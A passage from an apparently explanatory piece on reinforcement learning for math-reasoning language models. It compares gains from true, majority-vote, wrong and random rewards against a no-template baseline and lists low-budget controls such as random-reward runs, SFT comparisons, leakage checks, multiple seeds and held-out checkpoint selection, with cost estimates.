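The same check changes the results for the five rewards. Liu and colleagues measured a score of 69.0% when the untrained model received only the question. Compared with that score, true labels gained 9.5 points, majority votes 7.5, wrong labels 4.5 and random rewards 1.8, while the format reward lost 5.8. The gain from random rewards is smaller than its standard error of about 2 points. The test settings may differ in other ways, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues also found that the apparent gains largely brought the model up to its score without a template.

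### Controls that a small budget can afford

Before training, it is worth testing the starting model on several prompts, using both greedy decoding and sampling, and reporting the best result as the baseline. Six more controls address the remaining explanations.

- **A random-reward run.** It uses the same problems and settings as the main run, and shows how much of the gain needs no information about correctness. One run is not enough, because the outcomes vary so much.
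- **An SFT run.** Training on a few hundred short correct solutions teaches the answer format. If reinforcement learning does no better, its gain may also be mostly format.
- **A second model family.** A reward that works only on Qwen models may depend on their pretraining. Llama or OLMo models of similar size are suitable, and Zhang used three families with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.
- **Fresh problems.** Generated problems can't have leaked, but they should include some that the untrained model can solve. Changing the numbers in old problems is not enough, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B remains accurate on such variants. Asking the model to complete truncated test problems is a quick check for leakage.
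- **Several seeds.** If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, three seeds per method can establish a difference of about 4.5 points at the usual 5% level, and five seeds a difference of about 3.
- **A separate set for choosing checkpoints.** A few hundred training problems, set aside at the start, can serve this purpose. The final test should then score only the chosen checkpoint.

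At PocketRL's price of $5.31 for a 1.5-billion-parameter run, three seeds with true rewards and three with random rewards would cost about $32. Repeating all six on a second model family would bring the total to about $64 if those runs cost the same. If that exceeds the budget, several shorter runs with different seeds are usually more informative than one long run.
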